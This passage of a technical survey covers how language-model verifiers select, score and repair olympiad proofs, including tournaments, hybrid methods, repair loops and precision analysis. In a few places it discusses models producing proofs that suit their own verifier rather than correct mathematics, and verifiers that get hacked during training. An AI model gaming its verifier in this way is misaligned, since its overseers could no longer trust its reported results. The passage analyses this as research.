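A verifier that gives each proof only one yes-or-no verdict can't rank the proofs it accepts, so it has to pick among them at random. The pick is then correct with a probability equal to the verifier's precision on that problem. In the earlier example of 100 candidate proofs, the verifier accepts 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones. If eight of the hundred are drawn, it picks a correct proof about 64% of the time. Random choice succeeds 20% of the time and the ceiling is 84%, so the verifier closes about 68% of the gap between them. With all hundred proofs available, its success rate rises only to 69%, which is its precision, while the ceiling reaches 100%. Drawing more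 proofs therefore helps little with single verdicts once the verifier is nearly certain to accept at least one.

### Tournaments and the hybrid method

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin et al., 2025) argues that scoring solutions separately fails to use a language model's ability to compare them, and that comparing them in pairs becomes inefficient as their number grows. Its method puts N candidates into one prompt and has the model reason at length before choosing the best. For proofs, researchers mostly compare candidates in pairs, using one of two kinds of tournament.

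In a *knockout tournament*, the model compares the proofs in pairs, advances the winners to the next round, and chooses the last one left. Each comparison eliminates one proof, so N candidates need N − 1 comparisons. *MaxProof*, a system built on the MiniMax-M3 model, also returns the winner of a tournament. In an *all-pairs tournament*, the model compares every proof with every other and chooses the one with the most wins, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons.

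The extra comparisons make an all-pairs tournament less vulnerable to chance errors than a knockout. Suppose that one of 256 proofs is correct and that the model picks it over each wrong proof 90% of the time. The correct proof must survive eight rounds to win a knockout, which has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In an all-pairs tournament, it can expect to win about 230 of its 255 comparisons, while a typical wrong proof wins about half, so the correct proof almost certainly comes first. This assumes that the model's mistakes are scattered. A wrong proof persuasive enough to consistently beat the correct one and the others would win both tournaments.

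Another drawback of tournaments is that a comparison produces a winner even when both proofs are wrong. With scoring, the user can compare a proof's average score with a threshold, below which it might be better to return nothing.

Mahdavi and colleagues combine knockouts with scoring. They stop the knockout when a small group of finalists remains, have the model judge each finalist many times, and return the one with the highest average score. The method reduces to a plain knockout when there is one finalist and no judging, and to plain scoring when every candidate is a finalist.

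The point of the hybrid is cost. In their largest proof experiment, Mahdavi and colleagues drew 256 candidates, kept 16 finalists and judged each finalist 32 times. If each comparison takes two proofs, getting from 256 to 16 requires 240 comparisons, and the judging requires 16 × 32 = 512 calls, for a total of 752:

| Method | Model calls | Proofs read, counting repeats | Stages that must run in sequence |
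|---|---|---|---|
| Score all 256 proofs, 32 times each | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1 |
| All-pairs tournament | 32,640 | 65,280 | 1 |
| Knockout down to one proof | 255 | 510 | 8 |
| Hybrid | 752 | 992 | 5 |

The hybrid needs about 9% as many calls as scoring every proof. Writing the 256 proofs takes another 256 calls whichever method follows. Comparing more proofs at once would save more calls. If the model could reliably choose the best of 16 proofs at once, 16 calls would be enough to find the finalists, though each prompt would be very long.

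The number of candidates determines which method takes fewer calls. With 16 candidates, an all-pairs tournament takes 120 calls, while scoring each proof 32 times takes 512. The tournament takes more calls only when there are more than 65 candidates.

The hybrid no longer guarantees that a good proof gets a careful reading. In the example with one correct proof and 90% reliable comparisons, the correct proof survives the four knockout rounds about 66% of the time, and later judging cannot recover it if it is eliminated. This is much less of a problem when several candidates are correct, since they would all have to lose to wrong proofs.

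### What the experiments found

| Experiment | Candidates | Random choice | Verifier's choice | Oracle ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LeanPRM* | 30 problems, 16 proofs each | 32.4% correct | 35.9% correct | not reported | at least 5% |
| ProofGrader | 29 problems, 16 proofs each | a little under 2.48 points | 4.14 points | 4.62 points | about 80% |
| Hybrid of Mahdavi and colleagues | one problem, 256 proofs | probably close to 0 | 50% correct | at most 100% | probably about half or more |

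The experimental setups account for as much of the difference between the rows as the verifiers do. *LeanPRM* tested a small model with no help on the problem, ProofGrader was given a reference solution to compare with, and the hybrid result comes from one problem chosen for the purpose.

**A small verifier with single verdicts.** *LeanPRM* tested a 4-billion-parameter verifier on IMO-GradingBench, which has 30 problems with about 33 human-graded proofs each. It drew N of a problem's proofs, had the verifier judge each one, and picked at random among those the verifier accepted, or among all N if it accepted none. The verifier's advantage over random choice grew as N rose to 8. At N = 16 it was 3.5 percentage points, or about one problem in thirty. Since the ceiling cannot be above 100%, the verifier closed at least 5% of the gap between random choice and the ceiling. It closed more than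 a fifth only if the ceiling was below about 50%.

The comparison verifier, trained in the same way on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels, reached 33.2%, about what its error rates would predict. It accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although only 30% were correct, and its balanced accuracy on the same benchmark was 57.0%. These figures imply that it accepted about 89% of the correct proofs and 75% of the wrong ones, so about 34% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Picking at random among those is therefore hardly different from picking at random among all the proofs.

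The same calculation overestimates how often the verifier trained on Lean's labels chose a correct proof. Its balanced accuracy of 66.4% means that it accepted correct proofs at a rate about 33 points higher than incorrect ones. With a base rate of 30%, its precision must then have been at least 39%, yet only 35.9% of its choices were correct. A likely reason is that precision pools proofs from all the problems. A verifier can raise it by accepting many proofs of easy problems and few of hard ones, but that doesn't help it choose among proofs of the same problem. No verifier can choose a correct proof when all the candidates are wrong. Balanced accuracy over a whole benchmark can therefore overstate the gain from selection.

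**A strong grader with a marking scheme.** *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tests ProofGrader on 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems from 2025 competitions. Experts marked all 464 proofs out of 7, and ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points. The paper's conference abstract says that this closes 78% of the gap, measured from the choices of a naive yes-or-no evaluator, which averaged 2.48, rather than from random choice. That evaluator's choices were only slightly better than the average candidate, so the share measured from random choice is slightly higher. It would be 80% if the average candidate got 2.2 points, for example.

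This is by far the best-documented large gain, but ProofGrader was given a reference solution and a marking scheme for every problem, and neither is available for an open problem. The developers also tested o3 as a grader without these documents, and its choices were significantly worse. On a separate set of proofs, removing both documents raised the average error of a single o3 run from 0.96 to 1.68 points, and its marks were on average 0.92 points too high. For example, o3 without the documents gave full marks to a proof of a 2022 Putnam problem and called it "essentially correct". With them, it found that a key inequality failed in some cases and gave the proof 1 point.

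The developers report that removing the documents brought the marks of good and bad proofs closer together, which would be particularly bad for selection. Proofs that o3 marked at 0 to 2 with the documents got 1.7 points more without them, while proofs that it marked at 5 to 7 got 0.8 points less. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because sorting proofs by one noisy mark always makes the extremes seem to move towards the middle on a second mark.

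Having o3 grade its own proofs made the test harder than it had to be. In the separate accuracy test, o3's grades were off by an average of 1.12 points on its own proofs, compared with 0.78 on Gemini's and 0.99 on DeepSeek-R1's.

An average mark also gives credit for partly correct proofs, which a person looking for a proof may not want. Mahdavi and colleagues reused these 29 problems and counted a proof as correct if it had at least 6 points. By that standard, only 14 of the problems had a correct candidate. The oracle's average of 4.62 amounts to about 134 points over the 29 problems. Between 84 and 98 of those points come from the 14 solvable problems, so between 27% and 37% of the total comes from choosing the best of 16 failed proofs on each of the other 15. Those choices are useful if someone will go on to repair the proofs, but the proofs can't be relied on as they are.

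Yang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of ProofVerifier on 18 recent competition problems. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, together supplied 48 proofs per problem, and experts labelled all 864. The verifier scored each proof by averaging eight verdicts. It selected proofs better than the same model did before verifier training, and matched or beat some of the leading closed models. Yang and colleagues published the results only as curves, which support this ranking but not an exact figure for the share of the gap closed.

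They also removed problems that were too easy or too hard, including those that no model could prove. If every remaining problem has at least one correct proof, a perfect verifier choosing among all 48 candidates would score 100%. The filtering makes differences between verifiers easier to see, but it also makes selection look more useful than it would be on a typical list of hard problems. ProofGrader's test kept the problems with no correct candidate, about half of its set.

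The mix of generators also makes selection easier. When some candidates come from a much stronger model, a verifier can choose better proofs by favoring that model's writing style, even if it cannot find any errors. This part of the gain would disappear if every candidate came from the same model.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether it is better to score proofs separately or compare them with each other. Dekoninck and colleagues found that an all-pairs tournament beat separate scoring. ProofGrader's developers found that their scores beat both an all-pairs tournament and a knockout for every number of candidates, and concluded that a scorer with good reference material matters more than repeated comparisons.

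Mahdavi and colleagues reran both methods on the 29 problems from the ProofGrader experiment and on 60 problems from Dekoninck and colleagues that each had eight proofs by o4-mini. Two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, served as judges. Scoring used the average of 32 judgements per proof, and the researchers repeated each experiment with eight random seeds because the results varied so much. Which method did better depended on the data and the judge.

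They also failed to confirm two of ProofGrader's findings. Marks out of 7 were not consistently better than yes-or-no verdicts for choosing correct proofs, and adding a reference solution or marking scheme to the prompt didn't help either method. Qwen3-235B did worse when given both.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from different measures of success. Marks out of 7 came out ahead when Mahdavi and colleagues measured the average mark of the chosen proof, which they attribute to such marks being better at finding the best incorrect proof. A marking scheme should help in the same way, because it specifies how much partial progress is worth. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the number of verdicts per proof. The yes-or-no evaluator in the ProofGrader study apparently gave each proof one verdict, so all the accepted proofs were tied and their original order decided the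 choice. Averaging 32 yes-or-no verdicts per proof can break such ties.

None of these comparisons is precise. Each of the 29 problems counts for 3.4 percentage points, so differences of a few points between methods could easily disappear on another set. Only 14 of the problems had a correct candidate, so no selector could succeed on more than 48% of them. Still, no method was clearly best, which suggests that someone with a few dozen candidates can choose between scoring and comparing them based on which takes less compute.

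The 2026 conference version of *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* recommends a hybrid as the best practical strategy, which first narrows the field by comparing candidates and then judges the finalists repeatedly. Most of the evidence for it comes from problems with numerical answers, which the researchers preferred because they are quick to grade. With GPT-OSS-120B as both generator and judge, the hybrid solved every problem of the 2025 AIME, an American contest with integer answers, in all eight runs. The researchers also used 19 harder contest problems that the model could solve sometimes but less than 70% of the time. Across the two sets, the hybrid clearly beat majority voting and did at least as well as a knockout alone. Majority voting can't be used for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have nothing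 in common that a program could count.

For the proof experiment, Mahdavi and colleagues chose Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, about polynomials with zero coefficients, because GPT-OSS-120B could only just solve it. The hybrid, with 256 candidates and 16 finalists, returned a correct proof half the time, while the baseline without the extra candidates and judgements never did. If correct proofs were as rare as this suggests, choosing a candidate at random would almost always have failed, and the hybrid closed roughly half or more of the gap between random choice and perfect selection.

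That would be an impressive result for a model checking its own work without a reference solution. But selection helps most on problems at the edge of a generator's ability. It can add little when nearly every attempt is already correct, and it can't help when every attempt is wrong, because the 752 calls then only determine which wrong proof is returned.

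## How can a verifier guide a proof while it is being written or revised?

Even when every candidate proof is wrong, a verifier can help the generator produce a better one. It can score unfinished proofs so that the generator continues only the promising ones, or point out flaws in finished proofs so that the generator can repair them. The systems below that reached gold-medal scores on olympiad problems all use the second method.

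### Scoring unfinished proofs

The usual method for scoring unfinished proofs is *step-level beam search*. The user sets how many partial proofs to keep, b, and how many continuations to try for each, m. The search then runs as follows:

1. The generator writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the b best.
2. The generator writes m possible next steps for each partial proof that remains.
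3. The verifier scores all b × m extended proofs, and the search keeps the b best.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the remaining proofs are complete. The search returns the one with the highest score.

If a verifier checks each step as it is written, the generator doesn't waste effort finishing a proof that went wrong at the second step. Suppose a proof needs 14 steps and the generator gets each one right 90% of the time. A whole proof is then correct about 23% of the time, and at least one of four separate attempts is correct about 65% of the time. If the generator instead writes four versions of each step, and a perfect verifier picks a correct one whenever there is one, the finished proof is correct 99.9% of the time. The generator writes 56 steps either way.

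This calculation assumes that every correct step is also useful. In the USAMO problem about sums of powers of binomial coefficients, a possible next step is computing the case k = 2, n = 5, where the sum is 252, which is divisible by 6. The step is correct and easy to check, but it doesn't help prove the result for all n. A step that starts a real argument is harder to check, so a verifier that scores only correctness will tend to rank it lower. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did for complete solutions, doesn't solve this. Four routine steps with scores of 0.99 each have a product of 0.96, while three such steps and a key lemma with a score of 0.8 have a product of 0.78.

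A verifier also cannot judge some steps until later ones are written. A writer may state a lemma and prove it a page later, and until then the lemma is an unsupported claim.

The alternative is to score a partial proof by how likely the generator is to finish it correctly. One can estimate this by having the generator finish it several times and counting the successes. On training problems with numerical answers, a completion counts as a success if its final answer matches the answer key. For proofs, a verifier has to read every completion. With 16 partial proofs, eight completions of each and eight checks per completion, a single step of the search would take 1,024 checks. Any completion that passed its checks would already be the proof the search was meant to find.

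Mahdavi and colleagues tested whether judging a proof step by step works better than judging it all at once. Their model divided a finished proof into steps, then judged each step in a separate prompt with that step highlighted. The proof passed only if every step did. Precision rose, but the true acceptance rate and overall accuracy fell significantly. They attribute the fall to requiring every step to pass. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps would reject about half of all correct 14-step proofs.

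Beam search tolerates false alarms better because it only ranks partial proofs, so a false alarm does no harm if the competing steps also get low scores. But judging partial proofs is harder, because the judge doesn't have the later steps that show what a step was leading up to. The judge in this experiment was given the finished proof.

Discarding weak-looking drafts early is risky even when the verifier can read a complete draft, and a verifier that reads only the opening steps has less information. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that officially took part in the 2026 IMO and repairs its proofs over several rounds. The team tested whether a quick filter, with three checks per draft, could decide which first drafts were worth repairing. For each problem on which the system had accepted a proof only after repair, they traced that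 proof back to its first draft. The filter would have discarded that draft in 44% of cases. Experts graded the 14 accepted proofs that came from the drafts the filter would have discarded, and found 13 fully correct.

### Repairing finished proofs

A finished proof is easier to judge because it has to stand on its own, and a written criticism shows the generator where to revise. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied this idea in a simple loop that used existing models and carefully written prompts, with no further training.

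The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. Under a different prompt, the same model acts as the verifier and writes a "bug report" listing the faults. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from the report. The model then revises the solution in response to the report, and the verifier checks it again. The loop accepts a solution that passes five checks and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

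The verifier's prompt is designed to make the report useful for repair by letting it cover several faults. If the verifier finds a false statement or an invalid inference, it stops checking whatever depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a case analysis. If a step is under-justified, the verifier notes the gap, assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues. When the model revising the proof disagrees with a complaint, its prompt encourages it to reword the solution to prevent the misunderstanding. This can clarify a correct proof, but it could also make a wrong one more persuasive.

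The loop solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite *MathArena* (2025), in which each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose one for human judges to grade. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points, Grok-4 earned 21.4% and GPT-5 earned 38.1%.

This baseline already includes sampling and selection, so the loop's advantage must come from something else. It may come partly from extra reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query and almost always used them all on the first draft, so each later step gave it more tokens to reason with. Huang and Yang don't say how many times they ran the loop on each problem, so we can't compare how much computation the two methods used. They also didn't measure the verifier's error rates, but their impression was that it seldom missed a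 critical error and sometimes flagged gaps that no mathematician would mind.

An outside test in *MathArena* supports the result. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loop scored 94.5% on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* applies the same idea to a large pool of proofs, again with one model as both generator and verifier. For each problem, the model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. The search selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and eight checks of each, favoring checks that found a fault. The model then rewrites each proof eight times, using a separate prompt for each check. The 512 new proofs join the pool, and the process repeats until a proof passes all 64 checks or for up to 16 rounds.

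Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is the strictest form of the all-accept rule. A wrong proof that passes 90% of checks would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. However, a correct proof that passes 99% of checks would pass all 64 only 53% of the time, so the search may continue after finding a correct proof.

Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of six problems from IMO 2025 and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Its proofs had passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, and the model usually identified real faults in its proofs for the others.

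There was no control run on the same contests, so these results don't show how much the criticisms contributed. In a separate experiment on problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the model revised each proof up to seven times using only its own assessment. The average score rose substantially with the number of revisions, but the scores came from the project's own verifier, which had also supplied the reward for training the generator. Some of the increase could therefore come from proofs that suit this verifier rather than from better mathematics.

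### A cautious verifier

*MaxProof*, which MiniMax published in June 2026, uses far fewer checks and aims to make each one more useful. A single model, MiniMax-M3, writes, checks and repairs the proofs and compares the finalists. As a verifier, it was trained to reproduce the verdict of the harshest of three judges, one of which looked for errors without a marking scheme.

For each problem, the model writes 32 proofs and checks each one four times, giving a mark out of 7 each time. A proof's score is the lowest of its four marks, and the search keeps the criticism that came with that mark. The model also writes a short summary of each proof's approach and main fault.

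Each round then selects four proofs to repair, favoring high scores but avoiding proofs that share a long opening, since these are probably near-copies. The model repairs each selected proof in two ways. In a *patch*, it fixes the faults named in the criticism and keeps the rest, while in a *rewrite*, it takes the faults as a sign that the approach is stuck and looks for another route. Both prompts include summaries of the other proofs, so the model can borrow their ideas and avoid their dead ends. The eight new proofs get four checks each and join the collection.

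The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two proofs score 7, so one problem takes at most 112 proofs and 448 checks. The four highest-scoring proofs then enter a tournament of pairwise comparisons, each decided by three votes.

Scoring a proof by the lowest of its four marks is deliberately harsh. *MaxProof* argues that wrongly rejecting a proof loses or delays only one candidate, while wrongly accepting one can misdirect the whole search. The search also never repairs a proof that scores 7, so a flaw that all four checks miss stays in that proof. Waiting for a second perfect score offers some protection, although two proofs revised from the same draft may share its flaw.

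Moshkov and colleagues measured what this kind of caution costs. Their system uses three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one trained further on worked examples of proving and checking, and one trained further with reinforcement learning. The two specialised versions check each proof eight times apiece, and the search accepts a proof only if it passes all 16 checks. They compared several acceptance rules on 300 difficult proofs, using the verdicts of a jury of three other models as the standard:

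| Rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, all 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Example-trained version, all 8 checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialised versions, all 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialised versions, at least 14 of 16 checks | 17.0% | 59.4% |

A rule that rejects four out of five correct proofs suits a search because a correct proof that is rejected keeps its high average score. It will probably be among the next proofs to be repaired, and it can still be the final answer if nothing passes. Accepting a wrong proof, however, can end the search. Allowing two dissenting checks made wrong acceptances about fifteen times as common.

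The 1.1% rate reflects only two errors in a selected set of proofs. The jury gave one of these proofs 6 points because of a minor formality, while the other had a counterexample and received 0. The jury's grading is also an imperfect standard. At the 2026 IMO, the same jury's total for the system was about two points higher than the official total, entirely because of two proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

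With its search, *MaxProof* scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 on USAMO 2026, above the gold-medal threshold in both contests. The same model scored 27 and 26 with a single attempt per problem. Experts reviewed the proofs the search returned and found that every proof with 7 points was complete and correct.

They evidently tolerated small slips. Part of the proof returned for Problem 1 of IMO 2025 concerns the six points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b at most 4. It includes the false claim that any line through three of these points is x + y = 4, although (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) all lie on x = 1. The slip is harmless because the argument only needs to rule out lines of a different kind, but a strict reading of the *DeepSeekMath-V2* rubric would lower the score to 0.5.

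On one problem, Problem 2 of USAMO 2026, a rewrite in the eighth round produced a proof worth 6 points, but the final tournament chose one worth 2. According to *MaxProof*, the comparison step chose the weaker proof for its style, and such errors are likely when the verifier's scores are close. If the scores were close here, the verifier had also failed to separate two proofs that were four points apart. The paper proposes larger tournaments and different comparison prompts to reduce these errors.

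It is also unclear whether the verifier was given a reference solution. In the description of the algorithm, it receives only the problem and the proof, but its prompt template in the appendix has a place for a reference solution. If the contest runs used reference solutions, their results would be weak evidence of how well the method works on problems that nobody has solved.

### More attempts or better ones?

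The four systems differ greatly in how much they write and check:

| | First attempts | Checks per proof | Repairs per round | Stopping rule | Most proofs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | 1 per run | 5 for acceptance | 1 | 5 passes | not reported |
| *MaxProof* | 32 | 4 | 8 | two perfect scores or 10 rounds | 112 |
| Moshkov and colleagues | 384 | 16 | 192 | 16 passes or 8 rounds | 1,728 |
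| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | 64 | 64 | 512 | 64 passes or 16 rounds | 8,256 |

Their contest scores mix several effects. A search writes more proofs than a single attempt, repairs some of them and chooses which one to return, and any of these could explain a rise from 27 points to 35.

*MaxProof* reports no run without the verifier or without repair. It argues that merely drawing 32 proofs per problem would add far fewer than ten points, but it didn't run that comparison. Its round-by-round scores allow a partial breakdown:

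| | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the first 32 proofs | 24 | 36 |
| Best proof after all repairs | 35 | 40 |
| Proof returned by the tournament | 35 | 36 |

On USAMO 2026, the first 32 proofs included enough good ones for 36 points. Repair added four points on Problem 2, but the tournament lost them. Perfect selection from those 32 proofs, without repair, would therefore have matched the final score, which contradicts the paper's argument about plain sampling, at least for this contest. According to the appendix notes, however, a perfect proof of Problem 6 appeared only in the fourth round. If so, repair contributed more than the table suggests.

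IMO 2025 shows the opposite pattern, with repair raising the total for the best first proofs by 11 points, from 24 to 35. But a single attempt scores 27, more than those first proofs. The best of 32 proofs cannot be worse than a typical one, so the single-attempt score must come from an unusually lucky attempt, a different run or a different way of grading. The eight-point gain over a single attempt is therefore less certain than the 11-point gain from repair, which at least compares scores within one search.

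A better test would hold the number of attempts fixed and vary how many are repairs. *OProver* (2026) does this for proofs in Lean. For proofs in ordinary language, the closest substitute comes from Moshkov and colleagues' experiments on 30 problems worth 210 points in total. The jury of models graded the proofs.

The version trained with reinforcement learning first wrote 128 proofs of each problem. The proofs that its own checks ranked highest earned 135 points. Another 128 fresh attempts raised the score to 139. If every further doubling added four points, 1,024 fresh attempts would earn about 147. The same version earned 180 points in a full search with at most 1,024 attempts per problem, where all attempts after the first 128 were repairs. The 33-point difference is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and numbers of checks, but it is still good evidence that repairing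 proofs gains much more than writing the same number of new ones.

Attempts from a different model also helped more than more attempts from the same one. Adding 64 proofs by the example-trained version, instead of another 128 by the first version, took about the same amount of compute and raised the total to 159. Each version could solve problems that the other couldn't.

Repair contributed less at the 2026 IMO itself. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Three of the four perfect proofs came from the first round, before any repair, and the fourth came from the second. First-round proofs earned 22 of the 30 points. The search continued on Problem 6 after the contest, and in the eighth round it found a proof that the verifier did not accept but gave a higher score than the submitted one.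 Human mathematicians unofficially gave it 4 points out of 7. The extra search used 610 million tokens, nearly as many as the 707 million used to find all six submitted proofs.

These results suggest that repair is most useful on problems for which the first attempts contain good ideas but no complete proof.

### Does the criticism itself help?

A repair prompt gives the model a second try, a draft to start from and usually the verifier's criticism. None of the comparisons so far removes only the criticism, so they cannot show whether it helps or whether revising the draft without it would work just as well.

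Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, provide the most relevant evidence. They trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write olympiad proofs and then tried several ways of giving it more computation per problem. They tested these on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader:

| Method | Average grade | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 40.0% | 94,000 |
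| Summarise progress and continue, three turns | 44.0% | 237,000 |
| Pool with criticisms, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2* | 54.0% | 1.61 million |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 56.9% | 2.05 million |

*Recursive self-aggregation* starts with a set of independent proofs. In each later stage, the model writes a new set, basing each proof on a few randomly chosen earlier ones. Qu and colleagues added a knockout tournament to choose among the proofs from the last stage. No verifier scores or criticises the proofs before the tournament, so the model has to identify the sound parts of earlier attempts without that feedback.

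This method scored 2.9 points higher than the one with criticisms and used 27% more tokens. The difference is too small to establish that it is better, because its grade had a reported spread of 5.9 points over three runs. But the comparison does show that a small model can greatly improve its proofs without explicit criticism. The criticisms might still save tokens, since the pool method achieved most of the gain with fewer. In preliminary tests with earlier versions of the model, Huang and Yang's loop helped only modestly, so its success with much larger models may depend on those models' ability to find and fix their own errors.

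An experienced human evaluator compared some of the proofs the small model wrote with and without the pool method. The style hardly changed, and the improvement came mainly on problems where the single attempt contained a serious but fixable mistake. The evaluator agreed with the automatic grader on most problems. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for Problem 2 of IMO 2025, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

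Moshkov and colleagues also found that the details of repair made little difference. In one test, they gave the model lessons drawn from all the attempts at a problem, much as *MaxProof* supplies summaries of the other proofs. This sped up the early rounds, but after ten rounds the system had accepted proofs of 42 of the 51 problems, compared with 44 when the model had only one proof and the criticisms of it. In another test, the model combined the useful parts of four different proofs. This method and ordinary repair each produced accepted proofs of 22 of 47 problems, with 21 problems in common. The system's own verifier judged the proofs in both tests, so the results show how often repairs satisfied the verifier, not how often they were correct.

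A verifier's standards can also steer a model away from good answers. On IMO-AnswerBench, where only the final answer counts, the pool method lowered the small model's score from 66.3% to 58.3%. Qu and colleagues explain that good solutions to such problems often skip details or make reasonable simplifying assumptions. Because of its prompts, the method rejects these solutions, and the model replaces them with more rigorous-looking ones that are sometimes less accurate. The same method raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model.

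## Why can an accurate verifier still choose a wrong proof?

Choosing among finished proofs and deciding when to stop repairing one both depend on the proofs the verifier accepts being correct. Accuracy, however, is the share of all the verifier's verdicts that are right on a test set, where correct proofs may be far more common than among the candidates for a hard problem.

### From accuracy to precision

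In the precision formula, bt / (bt + (1 − b)f), bt is the rate at which the generator writes correct proofs that the verifier accepts, and (1 − b)f is the corresponding rate for wrong proofs. Dividing the first by the second gives a simpler version in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted proof is correct = b / (1 − b) × t / f.

So acceptance multiplies the odds by t/f, while the odds before acceptance depend only on the generator and the problem.

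The 8-billion-parameter version of ProofVerifier judges 76.8% of its test proofs correctly, but it accepts about 43% of the wrong proofs (f ≈ 0.43) and about 90% of the correct ones (t ≈ 0.90). Yang and colleagues don't report these two rates, but their tables imply them. The test set has 141 correct proofs and 97 wrong ones. The verifier rejected 61.7% of the wrong proofs that misuse unjustified assumptions, 56.8% of those with incomplete logic and 55.6% of those that invent results. Weighted by how common each kind is, that comes to about 57% of the wrong proofs, so it accepted the other 43%. To reach 76.8% overall, it must then have accepted about 127 of the 141 correct proofs, or about 90%.

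With these derived rates, acceptance multiplies the odds by only 2.1:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 59% (the test set) | 75% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 2% | 4% |

The table assumes that t and f stay the same as the problems get harder, which is probably generous.

With single verdicts, precision also limits what drawing more candidates can achieve, as the example of 100 candidate proofs showed. To see how quickly the limit takes hold, let a = bt + (1 − b)f be the chance that the verifier accepts a given candidate, and let r = b(1 − t) / (1 − a) be the share of rejected proofs that are correct. If the user picks at random among the accepted proofs, or among all k candidates if there are none, the chance of picking a correct proof is

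precision × (1 − (1 − a)^k) + r × (1 − a)^k.

As k grows, (1 − a)^k shrinks to zero and only the precision remains. At a base rate of 10%, this happens quickly:

| Candidates | Verifier accepts at least one | Chosen proof is correct | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 93% | 18% | 34% |
| 16 | over 99% | 19% | 81% |
| 64 | over 99% | 19% | over 99% |

Sampling until the verifier accepts something has the same limit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found such a limit for programs checked by unit tests, and that no amount of computation raises it.

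Balanced accuracy, about 74% here, gives a more optimistic impression because it describes a choice between only two proofs. If one is correct and the other wrong, and a coin toss settles ties, a single verdict on each picks the correct one with probability (1 + t − f)/2, which is the balanced accuracy. But for a hard problem, the verifier has to pick a correct proof from among many wrong ones. With nine wrong proofs instead of one, the same verifier picks the correct proof only about 21% of the time.

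In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measure a verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two answers, before using the verifier. They worked with explanations of access-control decisions, where a program can compute the true score exactly. Even verifiers with inaccurate scores did no harm in training when their errors mostly left the ranking of answers unchanged.

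A less accurate verifier can even be the better one for selecting proofs. In Mahdavi and colleagues' comparison of whole-proof and step-by-step judging, GPT-OSS-120B judged 429 contest proofs, each by a majority of five verdicts. When it judged whole proofs, it was right 89.1% of the time, but only 73.6% of the proofs it accepted were correct. When it judged step by step, its accuracy fell to 85.1%, but 89.4% of the proofs it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about 22% of all the proofs were correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been 78% accurate. Step-by-step judging accepted only 36% of the correct proofs, compared with 79% for whole-proof judging, but someone with plenty of candidates and no way to check the result might still prefer it.

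### How many wrong proofs does a test need?

Rearranging the precision formula gives the largest false acceptance rate that a user can tolerate. For a target precision P,

f ≤ bt(1 − P) / (P(1 − b)).

To show that f is below some limit, one can run the verifier on n wrong proofs and hope that it accepts none. If its true rate were f, this would happen with probability (1 − f)^n. That has to be at most 5% for 95% confidence, so n has to be about 3/f. For a precision of 95% and t = 0.9:

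| Base rate | Largest tolerable f | Wrong proofs needed, with none accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0% | about 150 |
| 10% | 0.53% | about 570 |
| 2% | 0.097% | about 3,100 |

Accepting even one wrong proof would raise the last number to about 4,900. ProofVerifier's test set has only 97 wrong proofs. Rejecting all of them would show only that f, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong proofs, is below about 3%. At a base rate of 2%, that guarantees a precision of just 38%.

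The calculation also assumes that the wrong proofs are independent. A hundred wrong proofs of one problem may all contain the same mistake, in which case they are equivalent to little more than one independent proof.

Running the verifier more often can't replace an independent audit of the answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this for reinforcement learning with a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. They compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. A fixed verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so no amount of analysis of its verdicts can distinguish them. This step of the argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to proof selection.

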